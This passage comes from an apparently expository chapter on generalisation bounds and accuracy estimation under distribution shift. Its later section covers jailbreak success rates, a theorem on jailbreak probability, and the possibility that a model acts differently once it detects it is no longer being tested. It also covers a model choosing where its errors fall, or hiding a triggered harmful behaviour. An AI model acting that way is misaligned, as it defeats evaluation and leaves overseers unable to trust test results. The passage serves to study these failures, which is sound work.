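Changing the colour of one pixel makes the KL divergence infinite, although the photographs hardly change. The Wasserstein distance W describes such a shift better. It is the smallest average distance by which we have to move the photographs of one distribution to turn them into those of the other. If the correct labels move with the photographs, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

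target loss ≤ source loss + L · W

Changing a pixel from red to yellow moves one colour channel over its whole range, which we call a distance of 1. If a network's loss changes by at most 0.05 over this distance, then L is 0.05, and a source loss of 0.03 gives a limit of 0.08. For the network that swaps its answers, L is at least 1 and the limit is useless, as it should be. The bound therefore depends on how the network responds to the change as well as on its source loss. Its weaknesses are that the values of L that can be guaranteed for deep networks are often very large, and that a changed photograph might not keep its label.

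Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address concept shift, a change in the labels that belong to given inputs. Earlier bounds measure it by comparing the source and target labels of the same input. If the source never produces that input, its source label is undefined, so this term can take any value. Chen and Xia instead use a version of the Wasserstein distance that pairs each source input mostly with nearby target inputs, and compare the labels within these pairs. Their bound covers classification and regression, and requires limits on how fast the model's output and the loss can change. They can estimate every part of the bound from samples, but estimating the concept shift requires labelled examples from both distributions, so the bound can't be computed without target data.

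*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (Wang, Chang and Wu, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to bound the squared error of transformers, the networks behind most language models, when training and test data do not overlap. In one task, the numbers have fractional parts below 0.5 in training and at least 0.5 in testing. Given a formal description like this, one can calculate the distance without collecting test data.

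Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, start with training data from several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They compare an unseen target with a weighted mixture of these domains:

target loss ≤ weighted average loss on the known domains + L · W(target, mixture)

The bound covers unseen domains, but its last term contains the target distribution, so it can't be computed without target data. For training, Yeom and colleagues hold out one known domain at a time as a stand-in for the target. They replace the Wasserstein distance with quantities they can measure on the known domains plus the diameter of the feature space, which is the largest distance between any two points in it. The Wasserstein distance can't exceed this diameter, so the replacement never gives a tighter limit than the diameter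 alone. It may still be a useful training objective, and the paper reports strong benchmark results for it.

### Mixtures of known conditions

If the target is exactly a mixture of the known domains, the Wasserstein term disappears. The target error is then a weighted average of the errors on those domains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A network with an error of 2% in daylight and 12% at dusk has an error of at most 12% on any mixture of the two. The developer can compute this limit without target data, but it is guaranteed to hold only if the new photographs contain no other conditions, such as fog.

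Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies mixtures that change over time, with financial markets as the main example. The data come from a calm regime and a crisis regime, and

future error − training error = (future share of crises − share in training) · (crisis error − calm error)

Suppose a model's true error is 2% in calm periods and 12% in crises. If crises make up 10% of the distribution that produced the training data, the model's true error on that distribution is 3%. If the share of crises later rises to 30%, the true error rises to 5%. The training data can be used to estimate the error in each kind of period if they include enough crises, but they can't be used to estimate the future share of crises.

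If the training data contain no crises, the two-worlds argument applies again. Poudel constructs two environments with identical calm periods and different crises. Every learner must do badly in at least one of them, by an amount proportional to the probability of a crisis, however large the training set.

Poudel's preprint also tests the penalty on 25 years of stock index data. When the penalty was calculated with the share of crises that later occurred, it had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the actual gaps. Estimates from the training period alone showed no significant correlation. The version that correlated with the gaps can't be computed before deployment, so Poudel describes the framework as a diagnostic tool, not a forecasting system.

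### A population of domains

Another approach treats the target domain as a random draw from a population of domains. Suppose a developer chooses 20 cameras at random from all the models on sale, takes 500 labelled photographs with each, and tests a network that was fixed beforehand. The average error over the 20 cameras is 3%, and the developer wants to know what this implies about a camera drawn at random from the same population.

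The average errors on the 20 cameras are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value of each is the average error over the population. The held-out bound therefore applies to the population average, with the number of cameras N as the sample size. The 10,000 photographs are not independent draws from the population, because the 500 from one camera share its lens and sensor.

For N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 27 points and the limit is about 30%, or about 22% with the kl form. Treating the photographs as independent would have given a margin of 1.2 points. Taking more photographs with the same cameras doesn't change the margin, but testing 1,000 cameras would reduce it to 3.9 points.

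This limit applies to the average camera, and a particular new one may be much worse. A ranking argument applies to a single new camera. If the developer tests 19 random cameras and then draws one more, each of the 20 has the same chance of having the highest error, so the probability that the new camera is worse than all 19 tested ones is at most 5%. This limit holds on average over possible draws of the 19 test cameras, and the probability may be higher for a particular set.

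If the developer also trains the network on photographs from these cameras, the bound must include a complexity term, and the sample size is still N, the number of cameras. With 20 cameras, the penalty in the square-root form of the PAC-Bayesian theorem is below 100 percentage points only if the KL divergence is below about 35 nats, even if the developer has a million photographs. It is therefore usually better to keep some cameras entirely out of training.

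Unlike most of the bounds above, these can be computed with no data from the target. They still assume i.i.d. sampling, but of cameras instead of photographs. Twenty models from one manufacturer are not a random sample of all cameras, and a future camera with a new type of sensor is not a draw from the cameras on sale today. For that camera, the problem of the two worlds applies again, unless the developer knows something about how its photographs relate to the old ones.

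## Experiments on estimating accuracy under distribution shift

The impossibility results allow new photographs to have any labels. In practice, changing the colour of one pixel rarely changes a photograph's correct label, so a measure without a guarantee might still predict the error on new data fairly well. Researchers have tested this by training networks on one distribution, measuring their errors on others, and checking which measures would have predicted those errors.

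### Twelve thousand networks in new domains

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections of images, each divided into several domains. In one collection, the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. The researchers trained each classifier on some domains and tested it on others, varying settings such as the batch size and learning rate at random. They scored each measure by Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranking by the measure and the ranking by error in the new domain.

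In the first test, the adaptation bound was loose because D, the divergence between the two sets of inputs, was large, while the joint error λ was usually small. One version of the full bound had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the target error, but this fell to 0.14 without λ, so the part of the bound that a developer could compute without target labels was a poor predictor of target error.

D can be large even when the shift does not reduce accuracy. Suppose all the source points lie in the left half of a plane and all the target points in the right half, and the same horizontal line separates the two classes in both halves. A vertical line separates source from target perfectly, so D takes its maximum value, but the horizontal line still classifies every point correctly.

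The table gives results for other measures. The last column combines each measure with the held-out source error in one formula for all the domains.

| Measure | Needs target inputs? | Rank correlation with target error | Combined with held-out source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source error | No | 0.71 | – |
| Entropy of predictions on source images | No | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Path norm | No | 0.39 | 0.70 |
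| Sharpness | No | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of predictions on target images | Yes | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fisher alignment | Yes | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Divergence D | Yes | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Adding the path norm or sharpness to the held-out source error did not improve predictions. Vedantam and colleagues also chose the sign of each measure to make its correlation with the error positive, but a developer would have to know the right sign in advance.

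The entropy of a network's predictions is zero when the network is certain and high when it spreads its probability over several classes. Overall, entropy on target images predicted the target error slightly better than the held-out source error did, but only because of the rotated digits (0.85 against 0.74). The held-out source error was the better predictor on the other two collections. Fisher alignment, which compares the directions in weight space that matter most on source and target images, did worse than either.

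The rotated digits also show a limit of measures that use no target data. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees did better on digits at 15 degrees than on upright ones. A measure computed from the source data alone gives a network the same value for both tests, so it can't predict this difference. The entropy of the network's predictions on target images differs between the tests, because the networks were more confident at 15 degrees.

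A measure that predicted error well on one collection did not always do so on another. The network's sensitivity to small changes in its input had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error on rotated digits, but a correlation close to zero on the other two collections.

Complexity may still be informative in simpler models. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) tested linear models, whose complexity is easy to control, on the same benchmark. It used complexity to explain why specialised training methods had given erratic results on that benchmark. But explaining differences between training methods is easier than estimating one network's error in an unseen domain.

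### Sharpness on shifted data

Intuitively, flat minima should help under distribution shift, because a network in a wide flat region should still have a low loss if the new data change the loss surface only slightly. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this by measuring the largest increase in training loss when each weight can change by up to a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%. This measure is related to the one that ranked networks best in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

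The first test used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones such as sketches.

The second experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. All but one had received further training on ImageNet with different settings. On three shifted image sets, the flatter networks consistently had higher errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima, but it also changes more of the features CLIP learned from its original, much larger data set, and those features work better on unusual images.

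The third test used 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed of their final training. They were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04.

A further experiment on CIFAR10 tested whether the larger data sets or the choice of transformers explained these failures. Among 200 small ResNets, sharpness correlated positively with test error within groups that shared data augmentation, but the correlation across groups was only 0.30, or −0.36 without a correction for the scale of the network's outputs. For transformers, the correlation could be as low as −0.68. On corrupted images, the pattern was even less clear.

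A simple model shows why no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its sharpness under random noise is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A predictor with coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 4 on both measures, while one with coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) scores 6 under random noise and 1.5 in the worst case. The first is therefore less sharp under random noise, and the second is less sharp in the worst case. Which one generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves few inputs or many.

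The networks in these two studies are old and small by current standards, so the exact correlations may not hold for newer models. The results still refute the general rule that flatter networks do better on shifted data.

### Test images from a generative model

A developer with no spare photographs could generate some. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, tried this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real ones. The method has three steps:

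1. Train a GAN on the classifier's own training set, so that its generator produces an image for any requested class.
2. Generate at least as many labelled images as there are in the training set.
3. Use the classifier's accuracy on these images as the estimate of its test accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on networks with many different architectures. Kendall's τ between estimated and true accuracy was 0.85 on CIFAR10 and 0.80 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The estimates were also close in absolute terms, with an R² of 0.80 on CIFAR10 and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet without any fitted correction. The researchers also tested the method on six of the eight sets of networks from the 2020 prediction contest, and it beat all three winning teams on four of them. They left out the two sets trained on flowers and pets because standard GAN training did not work well on such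 small and uneven image collections.

These results are surprising because GANs often reproduce only a small part of the variety in their training data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues found that, in the internal features of classifiers that fitted the training set almost perfectly, the generated images resembled the test images more closely than the training images did. A classifier may represent memorised photographs differently from new ones, and the generated images are new to it.

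The method can only estimate accuracy on the source distribution, and all of these tests used source test sets. The generator depends only on the training photographs and random numbers, neither of which contains information about the target, so the estimate is the same for every new camera. If every training photograph has a red corner pixel, a good generator will reproduce it, and the method will estimate 97% accuracy for the network that swaps its answers when that pixel is yellow.

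Generating more images gives a more precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the generator's distribution, but does not reduce the difference between that distribution and the target. A developer could ask a general image generator for night-vision photographs of cats, but would then have to assume that its images resemble real ones.

### Confidence and agreement on unlabelled images

Unlabelled photographs from the new camera contain information about the target. The simplest way to estimate the network's accuracy on them is to average its confidence, but networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data.

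Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead estimate accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence is above a threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets the threshold using labelled source photographs not used in training. If the network gets 3% of these wrong, the developer picks a threshold, say 0.7, so that exactly 3% have a confidence below it. The photographs below the threshold need not be the ones the network gets wrong. If 12% of the new camera's photographs have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error on them is 12%.

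ATC assumes that the share of low-confidence photographs keeps matching the error rate. For the network that swaps its answers but remains just as confident, ATC would estimate an error of 3% when the true error is 97%. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across the shifts they tested.

In 2022, Christina Baek and coauthors proposed another method, agreement-on-the-line, which uses several networks. On many benchmarks, plotting networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives points close to a rising straight line. Fitting this line directly requires target labels. Baek and coauthors found that when the line exists, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on source and target data lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate the line without them.

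For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source photographs and 70% of target photographs, and another pair on 96% and 82%. On the line through these two results, target agreement rises by 2 percentage points for each percentage point of source agreement. Applied to accuracy, the same line gives a network with 97% source accuracy an estimated target accuracy of 84%. The actual method uses many pairs and first transforms the percentages to bring the relationship closer to a straight line. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the method may fail. But networks that share a mistake also agree, so the estimate can be wrong even when the rates do lie on a line.

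### A bound from deliberate disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit on the error instead of a best estimate. For two classifiers h and c, define

Δ(h, c) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source

Now let y be the function that gives every photograph its correct label. The rate at which h disagrees with y is simply h's error, so

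target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y)

The developer doesn't know y on the target, but can train a second classifier c, the critic, to agree with h on source photographs and disagree with it on target photographs. The method, Dis², then assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one for the correct labels:

Δ(h, y) ≤ Δ(h, c)

With n_S source photographs, n_T target photographs and probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

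target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) )

where the first two terms are now measured on photographs not used to train the critic. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A source photograph affects both the source error and the disagreement, so its total contribution can be anything from −1 to 1. This is twice the usual range, which leads to the factor of 4.

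Suppose h has a source error of 3%, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of source photographs and 12% of target photographs. With 10,000 photographs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, and the bound on target error is 3 + (12 − 1) + 3.4 = 17.4%. With 68 target photographs, as in some of the benchmarks, the last term alone is 19 points.

The adaptation bound uses the worst pair of models, whereas Dis² fixes one model as h, the network under test, and searches only for the other, called the critic. The critic must be a linear function of h's internal features or of its output scores. An unrestricted critic could usually agree with h on every source photograph and disagree on every target photograph, which would raise the upper limit on h's error to 100%.

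This restriction is an assumption about which labels are plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source implies a low target error, the error is more likely to be low than the true labelling is to be very complicated. The Occam bound also relies on simplicity, but that of the trained network rather than the true labels. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so only target labels can settle whether it holds. Unlabelled photographs do give a rough indication. Rosenfeld and Garg noticed that a critic trains more slowly when it has too few features, and they turned this into a score that roughly tracks how tight the bound is.

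The network that swaps its answers shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose it computes its usual scores for "cat" and "dog" and exchanges them when the pixel is yellow. A yellow-pixel dog then gets scores like those of a red-pixel cat. A critic that takes only the scores as input can't distinguish the two, so it disagrees with the network about equally often on both distributions. The limit on the error is then about 6%, but the true error is 97%. A critic that uses internal features might detect the pixel and give a much higher limit.

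Rosenfeld and Garg predicted a more realistic failure before testing for it. Domain-adversarial training methods penalise internal features that differ between source and target. If a critic had a large discrepancy Δ, one could easily tell source from target by labelling a photograph "target" whenever the critic and h disagree. With equal numbers of source and target photographs, this rule is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If training ensures that no such rule is right more than 55% of the time, Δ can't exceed 10 points, even if the network's error rate is much higher.

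The tests covered 11 image benchmarks and several training methods. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the true error exceeded the bound in 1.1% of cases when the critic used output scores, and never when it used the full features. With domain-adversarial training, the bound based on output scores failed in 25% of cases. The 1.1% may slightly understate the failure rate on other data, because Rosenfeld and Garg chose output scores after seeing that they gave tighter bounds that still held on these benchmarks.

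### Allowing for overlap between the distributions

Dis² trains the critic to agree with the network on photographs from the source and disagree with it on photographs from the target. These goals conflict when photographs from the new camera look just like the old ones, as some may. The resulting critic can disagree more than necessary, which makes the limit too high.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) first train a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs. When training the critic, they weight the disagreement on each target photograph by the probability the classifier assigns to "target". Target photographs that look like source photographs therefore add little to the disagreement the critic is trained to produce.

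Their bound also assumes that, in the region of overlap, the network makes no more mistakes on the target than on the source. It applies the assumption about the critic only outside that region. For any given critic, the bound does not improve on Dis² in theory, and the gain comes from finding a less pessimistic critic.

The table shows results from Mishra and Liu, who repeated the earlier experiments on most of the same image benchmarks and added a collection of online comments. The average miss is the mean absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy. The failure rate is the share of cases in which true accuracy was lower than predicted. Both bounds use δ = 0.01.

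| Method | Average miss, ordinary training | Failure rate, ordinary training | Average miss, domain-adversarial | Failure rate, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 90% | 10.9 points | 97% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 71% | 8.3 points | 80% |
| Dis², output scores | 15.3 points | 1.1% | 8.8 points | 25% |
| ODD, output scores | 11.9 points | 6.6% | 7.4 points | 27% |
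| Dis², internal features | 28.4 points | 0% | 18.9 points | 0% |
| ODD, internal features | 25.4 points | 1.1% | 16.6 points | 6.7% |

ATC is meant to match the true error, so it would be too low about half the time even if its misses were balanced. Its 71% shows that it was usually too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg found that ATC and other estimates became more optimistic as the true error grew, so they were least reliable when the network performed worst. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin tuned on the other benchmarks. The adjusted estimates still fell somewhat short of the intended reliability, and their average miss was larger than that of Dis².

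ODD is tighter than Dis², but with output scores it failed in 6.6% of cases, above the 1% the theorem allows. Mishra and Liu suspect that their classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. They leave language models that produce free text to future work because it is not obvious what disagreement between two such models should mean.

### How much each kind of access helped

| Target data | Method | Assumption | Accuracy reached | Known failures |
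|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Path norm, sharpness | Networks that look better on the source are better on the target | Rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.12 | Sharpness can rank networks in the wrong order |
| None | Synthetic images from a GAN | The generated images represent the target | τ of 0.80 to 0.85, tested only without shift | No information about the shift; small or uneven training sets |
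| Unlabelled inputs | ATC | Low confidence matches errors as it does on the source | Average miss of 6.6 points | Usually too optimistic, especially when the error is high |
| Unlabelled inputs | Agreement between networks | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Not part of the comparison above | Shifts without a clear line; shared mistakes |
| Unlabelled inputs | Dis² | The critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one | Average miss of 15.3 points, 1.1% failures | Domain-adversarial training |
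| Unlabelled inputs | ODD | As for Dis² outside the overlap, and no extra errors within it | Average miss of 11.9 points, 6.6% failures | Overestimated overlap; domain-adversarial training |

Unlabelled inputs helped more than the complexity measures. In the one study that compared both on the same networks, the entropy on target images had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the error, against 0.39 for the path norm. The other rows come from different experiments and mix rankings with numerical estimates, so they are harder to compare. But unlike complexity measures computed from the source, ATC, Dis² and ODD all produce an estimate or limit that can change with the target.

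The advantage depends on how a method uses the inputs. The divergence D also requires them, but its rank correlation with the error was only 0.15, barely above the 0.12 for sharpness. A held-out source test had a rank correlation of 0.71, almost as high as that of the entropy on target images.

A few labels would be more useful than any of these methods. For a network with a true error of 30%, about 30 labelled target photographs give an estimate that is off by around 6.6 points on average, the same as ATC. About 100 give a held-out bound with a margin of 15 points at 99% confidence, similar to Dis² but without an assumption about the critic. Unlabelled photographs are therefore most useful when even a hundred labels are hard to get, for instance because each requires a medical test.

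## Rare and provoked failures after deployment

A hundred labelled examples can give a fair estimate of a network's average error on new data. For some uses, the average is not enough. An error rate of 0.03% is excellent for sorting photographs, but a language model that gives dangerous instructions in 0.03% of its answers could do so hundreds of times a day.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a language model on 10,000 independent requests of the kind users will send, and the model never fails. At 95% confidence, the held-out bound for zero mistakes still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses.

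| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

If the true failure rate is one in a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of finding a failure. A certificate computed from training data gives a looser limit on the failure rate than a test of the same size. For a model with a 1,000-bit description and no mistakes on a million training examples, the Occam argument gives a limit of 0.07%, or about 710 failures in a million uses.

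These limits assume that requests after deployment resemble the test requests. But an attacker who finds a single request on which the model fails can send it a million times. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) measured how often a safety-trained language model complied with 100 harmful requests. The model never complied when asked directly, so the held-out limit for direct requests is 3%. An automated jailbreak, which is an attack that changes a prompt to get around a model's safety training, succeeded for 61 of the requests.

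The model itself might also behave differently after deployment. If it can distinguish tests from real use, the tests are a sample from the wrong distribution. The two-worlds argument then applies, because a model that stays safe after deployment could give the same test results as one that does not.

### What the Alignment Project asks of learning theory

AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, has published a list of open questions for learning theory. It warns that safety arguments based on average behaviour do not give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Several of its questions ask for bounds on such failures:

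- Can a PAC-Bayesian or compression bound limit the jailbreak probability that remains after a model is told to check its own output?
- Given some assumption about the attacker's power, how much harm could the model's mistakes cause?
- If someone discovers a harmful prompt after deployment, how much extra data or how large a change to the weights would provably rule it out?
- How quickly does further training make a model forget its safety constraints, and can theory limit that rate?

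AISI says it knows of no earlier work on any of the four questions. It also asks whether a version of the Littlestone dimension could predict resistance to jailbreaks. This complexity measure describes how hard a class of models is to learn when an adversary chooses the examples one at a time, so it does not rely on i.i.d. data.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute hopes to prove that certain training methods make a system honest in all but a small share ε of cases. The team points out that standard theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur.

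This matters for one remedy the team mentions, averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the result. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong only 0.03% of the time. If it deliberately gives wrong answers to the same 1% of questions, possibly the ones that matter most, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

Existing theorems can partly answer the question about jailbreaks. They can limit how often a fixed attack program succeeds against the model when it starts from a random harmful request, with each success counted as a loss of 1. The program may adapt its prompts to the model, because the PAC-Bayesian proof only needs independent requests and random numbers. With 10,000 training requests, no successful attacks and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, the limit on the success rate for new requests is about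 10%. This limit applies only to that program, because a new kind of attack has a different loss, which the old results do not bound.

### A PAC-Bayesian analysis of jailbreaking

Su and colleagues used PAC-Bayesian theory to study whether a language model will learn harmful behaviour from its training text. They divided each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The loss is the total variation distance between the model's distribution over answers and the real-world distribution.

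If a share α of the prompts concern harmful concepts, their theorem gives

average loss on harmful prompts ≤ ( training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ) ) / α

A low value here is bad for safety because it means the model imitates the harmful answers well. The theorem assumes i.i.d. prompts and covers only direct prompts from the training distribution, so it does not bound what an attacker can do.

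Su and colleagues argue that the bound is non-vacuous, using a rough estimate instead of a computed certificate. They put the KL divergence at one nat per weight and the number of distinct prompts at more than 10 billion. For a billion weights and 10 billion prompts, the square root in the bound is about 0.22. The limit for harmful prompts divides this by α, the share of prompts that are harmful, so it is vacuous unless α is above 22%. They cite an estimate that 0.2% of the documents in one training collection were harmful, but consider it far too low.

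A more basic problem with the estimate is that its prior depends on the training data, because the noise in each weight is proportional to that weight's size after training. The theorem does not allow this dependence.

Another theorem in the paper concerns jailbreaks directly. It gives a lower limit on the probability that a safety-trained model can be jailbroken on a given harmful concept, whereas AISI asks for an upper limit:

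probability of a jailbreak ≥ 1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the share of harmful answers among all possible answers and with the attacker's power. The factor γ measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the region that is safe from the attacker, compared with choosing output distributions uniformly at random.

The theorem assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, even if improbable, and that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution a certain distance towards those answers just by changing the query. The conclusion that jailbreaks are unavoidable then depends on γ.

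For example, suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, and a jailbreak occurs when the harmful answers have a total probability of at least 5%. Even without any change to the query, 1 − Φ(a) is about 6 × 10⁻¹³. This makes a jailbreak almost certain for moderate values of γ, but the limit falls to zero once γ exceeds about 1.7 × 10¹². Safety training could easily produce such a value, since halving the probabilities of 41 answers and giving the difference to one safe answer could raise γ to 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 × 10¹². The theorem therefore explains how jailbreaks can survive safety training, but does not prove that they must.

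The paper's practical proposal does not depend on these calculations. Ordinary safety training penalises a model for moving away from its earlier answers, which helps to preserve the harmful ones. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues instead penalise it for moving away from the answers its earlier version gives when a safety instruction is added. On the 100 requests, this lowered the average success rate across direct requests and ten kinds of attack from 28% to 21%. The attack that had succeeded 61 times still succeeded 53 times.

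### The local learning coefficient

Some safety researchers hope to detect dangerous changes inside a model before they appear in tests. One candidate signal is the local learning coefficient, a complexity measure from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

The local learning coefficient λ describes how the loss behaves around weights that minimise the expected loss in their neighbourhood. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. For two weights, λ is then 1, but if only one of them affects the loss, λ is 1/2. Simpler solutions therefore have lower coefficients.

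Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use Watanabe's formula for a local version of the marginal likelihood. Let Z be the probability that the networks in this neighbourhood give to the n training labels, averaged over the prior. For large n,

−ln Z ≈ n · (training loss) + λ ln n

One more training example raises the last term by λ·( ln(n + 1) − ln n ), which is about λ/n. The expected log loss of a Bayesian learner on the next example exceeds the minimum by the same amount, which is 0.01 nats when λ = 500 and n = 50,000. The formula is an approximate equality rather than an upper bound, but it applies to an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, and ordinary training only resembles Bayesian learning.

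The safety concern is that training might prefer a simple, harmful solution to a complex, intended one. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example but its coefficient is lower by 100. By the formula, the Bayesian learner prefers it as long as

n / ln n < 100 / 0.001 = 100,000

which holds up to about 1.4 million examples. With more data, the learner switches to the intended solution. If both solutions fit the training distribution equally well, the switch never happens. A low value of this complexity measure is then a good sign for the error on the training distribution, but not for safety.

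Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments on transformers that learned a regression task from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorising one with a higher coefficient. AISI asks whether measuring the coefficient during training could predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. If so, it would be a useful warning, although a change in the coefficient would not identify what the model had learned.

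The formula concerns the training distribution, because both the loss and λ depend on which data the developer uses. In the cat-and-dog example, a weight that matters only for yellow-pixel photographs has no effect on the loss over red-pixel ones, so it is a flat direction and adds nothing to λ. A harmful behaviour whose trigger never occurs in the training data could likewise leave the loss and λ unchanged. The developer could measure λ on yellow-pixel photographs instead, but would need labelled examples of them.

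### Proving accuracy from an explanation of the network

A developer who can describe the inputs exactly does not need a sample. A network that should output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to run in practice.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) shortens such proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. The paper studies small transformers with one attention layer, trained to find the largest of K numbers. If an analysis finds that such a network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can compare the attention given to the two numbers in each pair, which takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, and use a worst-case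 bound for everything else.

The result is a lower limit on accuracy that holds with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ. If the limit is 100%, an attacker cannot find a failing input among those the description covers. A limit of 99.99% is still an average, and an attacker could use only any inputs on which the model fails.

Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network could make the proofs shorter. The main obstacle is structureless errors, their term for the many small effects that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the case where these all act in the worst direction, so a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to 10. With random signs, their total would typically be about 1. The same kind of worst-case reasoning makes products of norms so large. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which would give up the strict guarantee.

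The networks in this work lacked the fully connected layers and normalisation of ordinary transformers, but one part of the proof was still hard to shorten. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists further work from 2024 and 2025 on compact proofs. It recommends such proofs mainly for grading explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

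Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, seek an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. They define low-probability estimation as estimating the probability that a model's output has some formally defined property on inputs from a given distribution. If this probability is far below 1/n, n random inputs will almost always produce no outputs with the property, so sampling cannot reliably distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

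Their test case was the probability that a transformer's top prediction is a particular token. They used networks with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The method was then tested on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (At 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences, so those reference values are noisy.)

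One group of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and corrects for how improbable those inputs are. If a tenth of the inputs from the search produce the token, and each is ten million times less likely under the original distribution than under the search, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The correction uses the exact probability of every input, so it requires a formal description of the input distribution.

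Another method splits the network's activation just before the output into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs each such part with the remainder from every input. 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replace this recombination with a series of less rare events. They start with typical activations and keep those that come closest to producing the target token. They then copy these, change the copies at random without letting them drop below the level of closeness already reached, and repeat. If a tenth are kept in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The random changes follow a distribution fitted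 to the activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong.

They compared the methods on 256 tokens with the same networks and input distributions.

| Method | Typical error on the rarest tokens |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often finds no suitable input and returns zero |
| Recombining activations | Estimates too high |
| Series of less rare events | Closer to the truth on average, but more scattered and sometimes far too low |

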